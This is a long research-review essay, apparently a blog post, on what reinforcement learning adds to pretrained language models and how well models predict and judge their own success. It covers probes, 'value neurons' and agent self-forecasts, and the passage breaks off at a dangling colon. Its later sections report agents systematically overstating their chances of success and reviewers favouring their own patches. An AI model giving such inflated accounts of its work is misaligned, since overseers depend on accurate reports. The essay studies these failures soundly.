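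On this view, pretraining teaches a model reasoning steps such as continuing a line of thought, backtracking or questioning an assumption, and reinforcement mainly teaches it when to use them. Byrnes relies on *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), in which researchers steered a pretrained model's activations towards particular kinds of reasoning step. When they tried to match a model trained by reinforcement, steering only about 5–12% of tokens closed most of the gap between the two models. Supervised fine-tuning on another model's reasoning, by contrast, seemed to install mechanisms that the pretrained model lacked. Byrnes treats this only as a good default picture, since the models were small and are now old.

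### Why a few bits can matter

Several readers replied that some bits matter more than others. A general habit of reasoning might take very few bits and affect everything the model does, while a fact such as which pastry a certain bakery sells also takes bits but hardly matters. One reader pointed out that a complete reinforcement learning program fits in about 500 lines of code.

Byrnes suggested that reinforcement might account for only 0.01% of the information from training and, unless learning rates differ greatly, a similar share of the change in the weights. But the policy-gradient rule adjusts the weights for every token of an attempt, and the score sets only the size and sign of those adjustments. A one-bit score can therefore change the weights about as much as thousands of tokens of pretraining text. I think this undermines Byrnes's claim about the weights but not the one about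 information.

Barber and Denain, in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and automatic checkers that models practise on. A company might spend this much even if reinforcement teaches a model little. Byrnes argues that the change is small but is exactly the one companies want, and that imitation can supply it only when a better model already exists to copy. Pretraining also has diminishing returns. If the part of the pretraining loss that training can still remove shrinks with the 0.05 power of computation, ten times the computation removes only about 11% of it, so a company may gain more by spending the next dollar on reinforcement.

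In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, Millidge (2026) asks how reinforcement can be the less efficient method when it often produces large gains within ten training steps, which pretraining almost never does. Millidge speculates that most of the bits pretraining provides are noise for any one task, while the single bit in a reinforcement score indicates whether the model succeeded. Some pretraining bits, for instance, help the model predict the exact wording of a sentence in the middle of a solution, which seldom affects whether the solution works.

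Millidge acknowledges that reinforcement also has plenty of noise, because the score does not identify which steps led to it. One piece of evidence in the essay is that next-token training on a model's own successes works less well than policy gradients, even though it provides a signal at every token. But policy gradients also use the failures, which could explain some of the difference.

Still, the few bits that reinforcement provides can move a model only a short way. Reinforcement needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, so developers add "mid-training", a stage of next-token prediction on text that resembles the behaviour they want. Millidge adds that in a large model a small change in the weights can produce a large change in behaviour. If so, the size of the update is a poor guide to how inaccurate the model's earlier view of its own ability has become.

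### Twenty steps in a row

Suppose a task requires 20 independent steps, all of which must be right, and a pretrained model gets each step right 10% of the time. Its chance of finishing is 0.1²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, so a billion attempts would almost certainly all fail. If reinforcement then raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, the chance of finishing becomes 0.95²⁰, about 36%.

Byrnes uses a case like this to question a 2025 claim that long reinforcement runs find solutions entirely absent from the pretrained model. The pretrained model already got each step right 10% of the time, and most people wouldn't call raising that to 95% a discovery. But for someone who needs the whole task done, the model has gone from never succeeding to succeeding about a third of the time.

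Both descriptions are accurate, and I don't think there is a further fact about which is right. Counting bits doesn't decide between them. Raising the chance of success on one step from 10% to 95% is a gain of 3.2 bits, while the corresponding rise on a 20-step task, from 10⁻²⁰ to 36%, is a gain of 65 bits. But if all the steps are of one kind, the model may have learned a single lesson and applied it 20 times.

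Reinforcement could not have taught this on the full task, because every attempt would fail and GRPO gives no training signal for a group of identical scores. On single steps, though, 57% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one success, so training would have to start with short tasks and progress to longer ones.

Whether reinforcement adds abilities or selects among existing ones, a model will find it hard to predict its success on a long task, because small errors in its estimate of its accuracy per step compound. On a task with 20 independent steps, a model that put its accuracy per step at 90% when it was really 95% would forecast a 12% chance of success instead of 36%. At 99% per step, the right forecast would be 82%. Real steps are seldom independent, and a model that catches its own mistakes will do better than these figures, which makes forecasting even harder.

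### An ability that only looks new

The parity experiments of Tsilivis and colleagues are a clear case of selection, because the pretrained model already used the long, reliable method in 25% of its answers and made short guesses in the rest.

When the model always took the likeliest token, its accuracy jumped abruptly from chance to 100% because of how long and short answers begin. A long answer starts by copying the first number in the string, and a short guess matches that number half the time by luck. Out of 1,000 answers, 250 are long and 375 are short with the same first token. After that token, stopping is likelier than continuing, so a model that always takes the likeliest token stops and does no better than chance. Continuing becomes likelier once long answers exceed one third of the total.

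Each round of training on correct attempts doubles the odds of a long answer, so one round raises the share of long answers from 25% to 40%, past the threshold. If long answers had started at one in a thousand, nine rounds would have been enough to pass it.

On multiplication of five-digit numbers, the same recipe raised accuracy from about zero to 100%. The method was already in the pretraining examples, though the two scores alone would suggest that reinforcement had taught the model to multiply. In the hardest setting, with seven-digit numbers and working shown in only 10% of examples, the model never learned the method in pretraining, so reinforcement had nothing to amplify.

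Such a model has two success rates, depending on how software picks its tokens. Before reinforcement, the parity model is right 62.5% of the time when software samples tokens at random and 50% when it picks the most likely one. After one round, the same arithmetic gives 70% and 100%. A self-estimate that perfectly tracked the success rate under random sampling would be badly wrong about the other rate.

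### Chess moves that were nearly absent

In chess, researchers can examine every option a model considered because there are few legal moves and an engine can check each one. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games. They then fine-tuned the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they applied GRPO to puzzles, rewarding an attempt only if every move in the solution was right.

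To measure a model's preferences in a position, the study sampled 128 pieces of reasoning and averaged the probability the model then gave each legal move. On easy puzzles, reinforcement mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% into the top three. It also more often strengthened a wrong move the model already favoured, while the correct move stayed outside the top three.

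The moves from below 5% are the best evidence in this study against pure selection, but that range includes moves with a probability of 4%, which would turn up at least once in 16 attempts nearly half the time. Pass@k measures the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In the chess models, reinforcement clearly raised pass@1, while in the larger ones pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell. Shen and colleagues connect this to a finding by Yue and colleagues (2025) that pretrained models match or beat their reinforced versions when allowed enough attempts. On this measure, much of the gain is in reaching on the first try an answer that the pretrained model could already reach in several.

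Pretraining also determined much of the outcome. Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99, and models pretrained on more games improved faster. Based on a fitted formula, the best share of computation to use for reinforcement was about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million. A language model with a billion parameters showed the same link between pretraining and later gains in mathematics.

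The strengthened wrong moves make output consistency a less reliable way to estimate confidence. If a model used to spread its choices over several moves and now nearly always plays the same wrong one, it has become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Anyone who estimates confidence from consistency would trust the model more on the puzzles where it got worse.

The reasoning a model writes may not help much, because reinforcement can improve a model's chess while making its explanations of its moves less reliable. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) also studied chess, using a language model with 7 billion parameters. When they first fine-tuned the model to name the best move directly, reinforcement led to strong play, but the model's reasoning did not fit the moves it chose. When they first fine-tuned it on sequences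 of several moves instead, it played about as well and its reasoning did fit.

### Steps that nobody demonstrated

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) offers a stronger case for new abilities. The researchers pretrained a small model on an artificial language in which certain strings shrink to single letters. If "ae" shrinks to "c" and "bc" shrinks to "a", then "bae" takes two steps to become "a". The pretraining data contained only single steps. For the harder problems, the researchers limited output length so that a solution in single steps would not fit, and the model had to combine some steps.

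On the two hardest groups of problems, the pretrained model solved none in 1,024 attempts at each problem. After reinforcement, it solved such problems within 16 attempts, mostly by going straight from strings like "bae" to "a". The pretrained model may still have had a small chance of solving them, and it already had each of the component steps. But "selection" seems to me a poor description of the change, because the combined steps were never in the training text and the model reused them across problems.

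The reward checked only the format and the final letter, so responses with invalid shortcuts could also earn it. Next-token training on the model's successes trained it to repeat those shortcuts along with everything else. GRPO also compared successes with failures on the same problem. Invalid steps were more common in the failures, so GRPO mostly eliminated them.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, on simplifying logical circuits. The model learned to reduce "X or (Y xor Y)" to X in one step on seven of nine test circuits, although training had neither demonstrated nor required that step. A self-estimate based only on the single steps the model could perform before such a change would wrongly rate the long problems as beyond its ability.

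### What comes before reinforcement

Whether reinforcement widens what a model can do may depend on the training that came before it. Bansal and colleagues applied GRPO to early pretraining checkpoints of a model and found that it raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics. When they first fine-tuned the same checkpoints on worked solutions, reinforcement raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They guess that the worked solutions, which covered the same questions, had already taught the model the methods, so reinforcement could do little more than sharpen them.

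On harder competition problems, direct reinforcement helped less. Quadrupling the model's size raised its scores but not the gain from reinforcement, whereas adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining made the gain much larger. A pretrained model's pass@k, which developers can measure with little compute, predicted fairly well how it would perform after reinforcement.

Reinforcement on mathematics left scores on six general tests essentially unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them by 4 to 8 points on average. After such reinforcement, a model should therefore become more confident about mathematics and little else, since a general rise in confidence would be a mistake on most of what people ask. Testing whether models make this selective adjustment requires measuring their confidence before and after training.

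## Do models carry an internal signal of whether they will succeed?

A model's stated confidence depends on its activations, so researchers can test whether the activations themselves differ between tasks the model will solve and tasks it will fail. The activations usually do differ, often before the model has written the first token of an answer. It is much less clear what the difference consists of, or whether the model uses it.

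### How a probe works

To build a probe, researchers run a model on a few thousand questions and save its activations at the last token of each question. They then let the model answer and label each question 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The activations at one layer are a list of numbers, often several thousand long. A linear probe multiplies each number by a coefficient and adds up the results. Training adjusts the coefficients to make the sum high for questions labelled 1 and low for those labelled 0, while the model's weights stay fixed. Researchers then measure the probe's AUROC on new questions.

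In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used an even simpler method. They averaged the activations that came before right answers and subtracted the average of those that came before wrong answers. The result is a direction in activation space, and a question's score is how far along that direction its activations lie.

A high AUROC on new questions shows that the activations contain information about success that a weighted sum can extract. The model itself may never compute that sum, because the coefficients come from the researchers' labels. The information may also be mostly about the question rather than the model. Activations at the end of a question encode its topic, wording and length, and each of these helps to predict success. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted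 whether a model's first attempt at a program would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881, but the length of the prompt alone gave 0.657. The researchers had subtracted the part of each activation that length linearly predicts, which controls for length but not for topic, wording or any other feature of the prompt that predicts success.

### An early version

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models at Anthropic to predict "P(IK)", the probability that "I know" the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share of correct ones as the target. They made the prediction with a value head, a small extra output attached to the model, and fine-tuned the whole model along with it. This was not strictly a probe, since fine-tuning could create a signal as well as extract one.

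The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. Without further training, it reached 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.624 on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and 0.606 on completing stories. Its estimates also changed with the context. The model estimated an 18% chance that it knew which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. When a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question, the estimate rose to 78%, whereas a rating of the question's obscurity would not have changed.

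### Predicting success before the first token

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues computed their direction from trivia questions for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, without changing the models. Its AUROC on new trivia questions was 0.73 to 0.83. The same direction also worked on two other kinds of questions, with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.88 for naming the country a city is in and 0.68 to 0.83 for giving a person's year of birth. On GSM8K it did little or no better than chance, at 0.50 to 0.60. The models' stated confidence on the trivia questions had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.64.

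Another predictor had no access to the model's activations, only to a numerical summary of the question's text from a separate OpenAI model. It predicted correctness better than the direction did on trivia for five of the six models, but worse on cities and birth years for all six. The text predictor probably learned which trivia topics each model is weak on, which doesn't help with birth years, while the direction probably picks up something more general, such as how familiar a name is. Some models answered "I don't know" even though the prompt asked for a specific answer, and those questions had even lower scores than the ones the models got wrong.

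Although the direction found with trivia failed to predict success on GSM8K, probes trained on mathematics problems can predict success in mathematics. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained such probes and got an average AUROC of 0.84 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, with the most likely token chosen at every step. A predictor based on the words in the problem got 0.64.

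Predicting success became harder as the model reasoned for longer. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, has settings for low, medium and high reasoning effort. From low to high effort, its accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. This fits Nakkiran and colleagues' argument that a model can hardly anticipate an answer that depends on reasoning it has not yet written. The AUROC may also have fallen because the probe had fewer failures to learn from. A non-linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.76 at high effort, but was much worse than the linear probe at predicting the model's exact success rate.

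Lugoloobi and colleagues have used such signals to choose among five models or effort settings for each problem, based on each option's predicted chance of success minus a penalty for cost. On a standard set of competition problems, this matched the accuracy of the best single option at about 70% lower cost. The method should work about as well whether the probe detects self-knowledge or only how hard the question is.

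### Value neurons

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) examines where a model's activations carry information about whether it will succeed, and how that information changes as the model writes. The paper's value probe is a small two-layer network that predicts, at every token, the probability that the attempt will end in a correct answer. It serves the same purpose as a critic in PPO, but it uses the activations of a model whose weights are frozen.

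They trained the probe by temporal-difference learning, which compares each prediction with the next one and only the last prediction with the actual score. Suppose the probe predicts 0.5, then 0.6, then 0.3, and the answer is wrong, so the score is 0. The errors are +0.1, −0.3 and −0.3, and training reduces the sum of their squares. (A discount factor multiplies each later prediction, but at 0.99999 it has almost no effect.) Over many attempts, the final scores gradually influence the predictions at earlier tokens.

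Xu and colleagues prefer this to training every prediction directly on the final score, because a probe trained that way can rely on fixed features of the question. This advantage can only apply once the model has started writing. Before the first token, the activations depend only on the weights and the prompt, so any prediction made then is based on the question.

Xu and colleagues then removed most of the probe's inputs, which they call neurons. Each neuron is one number in the list that passes from layer to layer. They ranked the neurons by the total size of the probe's weights on each and deleted the lowest. In the early layers of a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the AUROC hardly changed even when only 1% of the neurons (a few dozen) remained. They call these remaining neurons "value neurons".

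They offer two reasons to expect so few neurons. The chance of success is a single number, so a handful of neurons could hold it, and one hypothesis about neural networks predicts that frequent, important features get dedicated space. But a single number can also be spread over thousands of neurons, and a flat curve does not rule out that a different few dozen would have done equally well. The overlap between models is better evidence. Xu and colleagues compared the top 1% of neurons in a pretrained Qwen model with the top 1% in a version trained further with reinforcement learning. The overlap they report works out to about 44% of each set, compared with about 1% expected by chance. A good part of whatever these neurons carry was therefore present before reinforcement learning.

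Before the answer, the predictions were only moderately accurate. Averaged over four models and two sets of problems, the AUROCs were:

| Predictor | AUROC before the answer |
|---|---|
| Value neurons | 0.67 |
| Length of the question | 0.62 |
| Linear probe modelled on Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | 0.60 |
| Stated confidence | 0.52 |
| Probability of the likeliest first token | 0.48 |

The value neurons' score uses the best pruning level in each case, which slightly inflates it, and for the smallest model, question length was a better predictor on both sets. The AUROC was mostly above 0.8 at the last token of a finished answer, on a different set of mathematics problems. This signal is retrospective, because the activations can by then reflect all of the model's working.

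### "Dopamine" neurons

In animals, some dopamine neurons become more active when a reward is better than expected and less active when it is worse. Xu and colleagues looked for something similar during a model's reasoning. They split each response into paragraphs, had the model finish the problem several times from the end of each paragraph, and used the share of correct answers as the chance of success at that point. A paragraph's error is the change in that chance, so a rise from 30% to 80% is an error of +0.5. They trained a second probe to predict these errors from the activations, using only paragraphs that changed the chance by more than 0.3. Again, a probe using a small share of the neurons did about as well as one using all of them.

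In the published examples, one neuron in the fifth layer peaks when the model finds the decisive step and dips when it makes a logical slip. These examples look cleaner than the average result. Across all layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between predicted and measured errors averaged 0.28.

Even so, using the signal improved the models' answers. At each paragraph break, the model wrote four candidate continuations and the probe chose one. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% when choosing a candidate at random and 67.3% when using the model's own estimate of whether a candidate was correct.

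### Zeroing the value neurons

Xu and colleagues tested whether the model relies on the information, which a probe cannot show. They set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in layer 2 of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning, then ran the model again.

| Test | What it asks for | Normal accuracy | Value neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
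| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Zeroing the same number of random neurons in that layer left MATH500 accuracy at 77.0%. In layer 5, zeroing the value neurons cut it to 1.2%. Xu and colleagues also trained a probe of the same design to predict the next token instead of the reward, and zeroing the neurons it relied on did not lower accuracy.

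These neurons clearly matter for solving problems, but the fall to 1.2% is, if anything, a reason to doubt that they matter because they carry an estimate of success. A student who lost all sense of how an exam was going could still do most of the sums. Damage this severe suggests that the neurons also carry something the model needs for the mathematics itself.

Answer length may also explain the contrast with factual recall more simply. A mathematical solution may run to hundreds of tokens and a factual answer to only a few. If the intervention added a 0.2% risk of a fatal error at every token, it would halve the success rate on a 350-token solution and reduce it by about 1% on a five-token answer.

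Xu and colleagues call their interventions preliminary rather than conclusive causal evidence, and they name two confounds. A probe trained on a different sample of attempts might select different neurons. The selected neurons also overlap with those whose activations are unusually large, and zeroing a very large activation could disrupt a model whatever the activation meant. When the researchers zeroed several kinds of neuron and weight known for extreme values, MATH500 accuracy fell no lower than 65.8%, which makes the second confound less likely to explain the whole effect. They credit an independent, pre-registered replication by Nell Watson with improving their understanding of the results.

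A more informative experiment would modestly raise or lower the neurons' activations. If the neurons carry an estimate of success, this should make the model more or less confident, or quicker to abandon an approach, without affecting its arithmetic. Xu and colleagues list this kind of targeted steering as a next step.

### Does a good policy contain an estimate of value?

Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to look for such a signal. Call the text so far the state *s* and a possible next token the action *a*. In a branch of reinforcement learning that rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied as well as for succeeding, the best possible policy π* satisfies

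log π*(a | s) = [Q*(s, a) − V*(s)] / τ

Here Q*(s, a) is the value of choosing *a* and continuing optimally, V*(s) is the value of the state before the choice, and τ sets how much weight variety gets. The argument is that a capable enough policy may encode values implicitly, because its probabilities are tied to them.

The policy's probabilities depend only on the differences between token values. Suppose two tokens have values of 0.9 and 0.8 in one state, and 0.2 and 0.1 in another. At a temperature τ of 0.1, the policy picks the better token 73% of the time in both states. The first state is much more promising, but a network could compute the right probabilities in each without computing how good its position is.

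Someone could recover the values by adding up the log probabilities along a whole attempt, but they would also need the attempt's score, which isn't in the model's context. The equation also describes an optimal policy, whereas the probe predicts how the actual model will do. Xu and colleagues say the argument is motivation rather than proof. It makes looking for a value signal reasonable, but the evidence that one exists has to come from the experiments.

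### Or is the question just hard?

All of these predictions might be based on how hard a question is for models in general. A probe that detected only this general difficulty would score well, because models mostly fail on the same questions.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, reflects what that particular model knows. They compared two models with the same design but different pretraining text on trivia questions that only one of the two got right. Model A's P(IK) averaged 46% on the questions only it got right and 41% on those only model B got right. Model B's averaged 48% on its own questions and 41% on A's. P(IK) therefore contained some information specific to each model, but not much.

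The fullest test so far, *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026), predicted each model's success with a probe on its own activations and with probes on other models' activations for the same question. Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the best outside probe generally did about as well as the model's own. But pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so an outside probe could succeed by detecting whether the model it was applied to would be right.

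Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions where the two models disagreed. On factual questions, a model's own activations now predicted its success better than the other model's activations did in all nine comparisons, by roughly 5%. On mathematics they gave no advantage. This is decent evidence that models have privileged information about their factual knowledge, which makes sense because the facts a model has stored depend on its own training. But the size of the advantage is probably inflated, because on these questions anything the outside model's activations contain about its own success predicts the opposite result for the model being tested, which handicaps the outside probe.

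In mathematics, the internal signal seems to reflect mostly how difficult the problem is. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), probes on four reasoning models ranked problems by difficulty almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.926 between any two models. Surface features of the problems explained about half of the variation in probe estimates.

Lugoloobi and colleagues report a "model-specific" notion of difficulty, but they compared it with difficulty for human students. Probes recovered how hard students found a problem (a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87) much better than the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64). The probes for the model's success still predicted its failures better than the student ratings did. This distinguishes difficulty for this model from difficulty for people, but not from difficulty for other models.

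### Present, used, and driving learning

*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* tests whether a model uses the information that a probe finds. The researchers pushed a Qwen model's activations along the direction that encodes difficulty. The probe's estimates in later layers moved as intended, but the length of the model's reasoning did not change. The model apparently does not use this direction to decide how long to think, which would be the most obvious use for it, though other behaviour may still depend on it.

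The best evidence that models use such a signal comes from Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*. They used reinforcement learning to train models to move through a maze of emoji, with a reward for reaching one emoji and a punishment for reaching another. They chose emoji with no obvious emotional associations. From the activations they extracted one direction for rewarded moves and a nearly opposite one for punished moves. On mathematics and general knowledge questions, the models' activations lay further along the rewarded direction when their answers were right, even among answers given with similar confidence. Pushing activations along the punished direction made models less certain and more inclined to backtrack or refuse, including models that had not been trained on the maze.

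So something that tracks correctness can change how confidently a model behaves, and it existed before the maze training. But it seems to be much broader than an estimate of success. The punished direction also aligns with negative emotion concepts and makes models describe themselves in gloomier terms. Pushing a model towards "things are going badly" might lower its confidence much as a bad mood does, without the model judging the question itself.

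Han and colleagues go further in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, suggesting that models use this direction to learn what to do. They show that training on rewards moves activations along it, but their abstract reports that the effects largely persist when supervised fine-tuning, which has no rewards, replaces reinforcement learning. Researchers could test whether the direction drives learning by blocking it during training and seeing whether the model learns the maze more slowly.

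In GRPO, the score used for learning comes from the checker, not from the model's "dopamine" neurons. A neuron that registers a bad step can influence the rest of that attempt, but it doesn't drive learning as the dopamine signal is thought to do in animals. Developers could change this by using the probes to score steps during training, as Xu and colleagues propose. They add that the probes estimate success for the model as it currently is, so the probes might need retraining if training changed the model substantially.

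## How accurately do models predict and judge their own success?

Users usually see only a model's stated probability of success, not its activations. In studies of models up to GPT-5.6 in late 2026, these estimates were nearly always much too high on average. Still, most models did somewhat better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from the ones they would fail.

### Forecasts before starting

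In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested models on 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. They asked each model for the probability that it would solve a task, and separately asked it to solve the task. They switched reasoning off so that models couldn't work out a solution before forecasting whether they would succeed.

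All the Llama, GPT and Claude models were overconfident, but most had an AUROC above 0.5, which is better than chance. More capable models made better forecasts only in the Claude family, where overconfidence fell steadily and AUROC tended to rise. But the Claude models started from a low point, and most still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. Models also seem to act on their stated probabilities, since in another of the experiments they accepted or declined paid tasks roughly as their own estimates implied they should.

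Overconfidence can also fall simply because a model gets better at the tasks. A model that always predicts a 90% chance of success becomes less overconfident as its success rate rises toward 90%, even if it has learned nothing about itself. Figures in *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) show how large this effect can be. The researchers gave three models descriptions of 100 tasks that an agent carries out on the command line, such as repairing a code repository, and asked for a forecast before any work began. One of the models was GLM-5.2, a large model with downloadable weights, and the other two have about 9 billion parameters.

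| Model | Average forecast | Actual success | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 13 points |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 22 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 38 points |

Overall, the models' forecasts differ by at most 9 points and their success rates by up to 31, so most of the variation in overconfidence comes from differences in skill. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Models would produce this pattern if they judged roughly how hard a task looks, without using any information about their own ability. On another task, however, Qwen3.5-9B predicted 18% and solved it once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and solved it 29 times.

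### Estimates during the work

Barkan and colleagues expected a model's estimates of its own success to improve once it had started a task and seen what it involved. They gave models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in a real software project, and allowed 70 tool calls per task. They asked the model for the probability that it would eventually succeed after each call, and once more after it had submitted its answer.

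All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates successes from failures, rose during the early steps and then fell below its starting value. This happened because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and slowly on tasks they would fail, so the two were easiest to tell apart early on, before confidence on the failed tasks had also risen. Most of the OpenAI models got better at telling successes from failures as they worked, and several Sonnet models improved when asked to reflect on the submitted answer.

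In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found instead that confidence fell as an agent's work progressed. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. A second agent, built on the same model, read the first agent's work when it was 25%, 50% and 75% complete and estimated its chance of success. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, ending below its actual success rate of 27%. The estimates of GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro each fell by 20 points.

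Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet". The doubt was mostly uninformative, because confidence fell by similar amounts whether or not the attempt later succeeded. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on attempts that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points).

The two experiments used different models and tasks, and they also differed in who gave the estimate. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, the working agent rated its own progress, while in the other, a separate copy gave the estimate and was prompted to look for signs of confusion. That prompt could lower confidence by itself, so neither drift is good evidence of a general tendency in models.

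An agent can also abandon the approach that an estimate was based on. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on questions that require long web searches. Halfway through, the models' stated confidence had an average AUROC of at most 0.60. The average was still below 0.70 at 90% of the way through, and it was 0.85 at the end.

In one example, an agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches as it kept changing its query, then rose to 95% when it found the right man. On the benchmark this question came from, 87% of attempts contained at least one change of approach, with an average of 8.5. Confidence correlated with the outcome at less than 0.15 before an attempt's last change of approach, and at 0.3 to 0.5 five steps after it.

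Even a high AUROC during a task may have little to do with self-assessment. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that successful and failed attempts differ in length, so a number that falls with every step can look like a good predictor. In its tests on simulated household tasks, an agent's confidence had an AUROC of 0.78 when the researchers pooled all steps, but at the first step its confidence was exactly 50% on all 64 tasks.

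### Judging finished work

Kaddour and colleagues also collected estimates before and after the whole task. The agent estimating beforehand could read the task description and existing code but could not change or run anything. Afterwards, a reviewing agent saw the finished patch (the proposed change to the code) but could not run the tests either. A second kind of reviewer was told to find bugs before giving its estimate.

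| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

After doing the tasks, Gemini had the largest gap between its estimated success rate (77%) and its actual one (22%). Its forecasts beforehand were even worse, averaging 99%, which left almost no room to rate one task as harder than another.

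All three models' estimates had a higher AUROC before the task than after it, even though the reviewers had strictly more information. The evidence for a real difference is weak. Claude's 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 0.49 to 0.78 before the task and 0.42 to 0.67 after it. If there were no real difference, the earlier estimate would still score higher in all three independent comparisons one time in eight.

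Asking the reviewer to look for bugs cut overconfidence by 13 to 15 points. The reviewer may have found real faults, or the instruction may have lowered every estimate. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on working patches and 12 on broken ones, so the instruction lowered them without helping the model tell the two apart. Rescaling GPT's ordinary estimates to fit the known results worked far better, with a calibration error of 0.01 instead of 0.30. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on broken patches and 5 on working ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. This suggests that these two reviewers did find faults, although neither difference was statistically significant.

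In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a small patch meant to make a library catalogue return an extra field. The reviewer looking for bugs gave the patch, which failed, a 25% chance after noticing that another part of the program would still leave the field out. Reviewing for bugs cost 52 cents per task, compared with 23 cents for ordinary review.

### Why a finished answer might mislead

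If seeing the patch does make judgement worse, Kaddour and colleagues suggest one possible reason: the reviewer focuses on how plausible the patch looks and neglects how hard the task is. In their example, the task was to add a dark-mode option to a web browser. The agent that forecast beforehand gave a 45% chance of success, reasoning that nobody was likely to guess the exact name of an internal setting. The reviewer saw code that looked sensible and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

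Another possibility is that models favour their own answers. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* by showing six models the same multiple-choice question and answer, with the answer placed either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer was in the model's turn, depending on how they asked for it.

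Moving the answer to the user's turn also improved calibration, but the test favoured this result. The researchers tried all four options for each question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong and almost anything that lowered confidence would have helped. The effect might contribute to the Sonnet models' rising confidence, since they were rating work in their own context. It is a poor explanation for Kaddour and colleagues' result, because their reviewers received the patch as another agent's work.

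Kaddour and colleagues also used 25 tasks to check whether models favour patches from their own family. GPT gave its own patches 74% on average and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. They interpret this as self-preference in GPT and the opposite in Gemini. A simpler reading is that GPT's patches were better, since both models rated them about 20 points higher and GPT solved more of the tasks in the main experiment.

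The reviewer might also be unable to see what is wrong. An agent corrects the mistakes it notices, so those left in a finished patch are mainly ones it did not notice, and a copy of the same model will probably miss them too. Finally, stated confidence may partly measure whether a model would commit to an answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that confidence was more closely related to this than to whether the answer was right.

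Different experiments could separate these causes:

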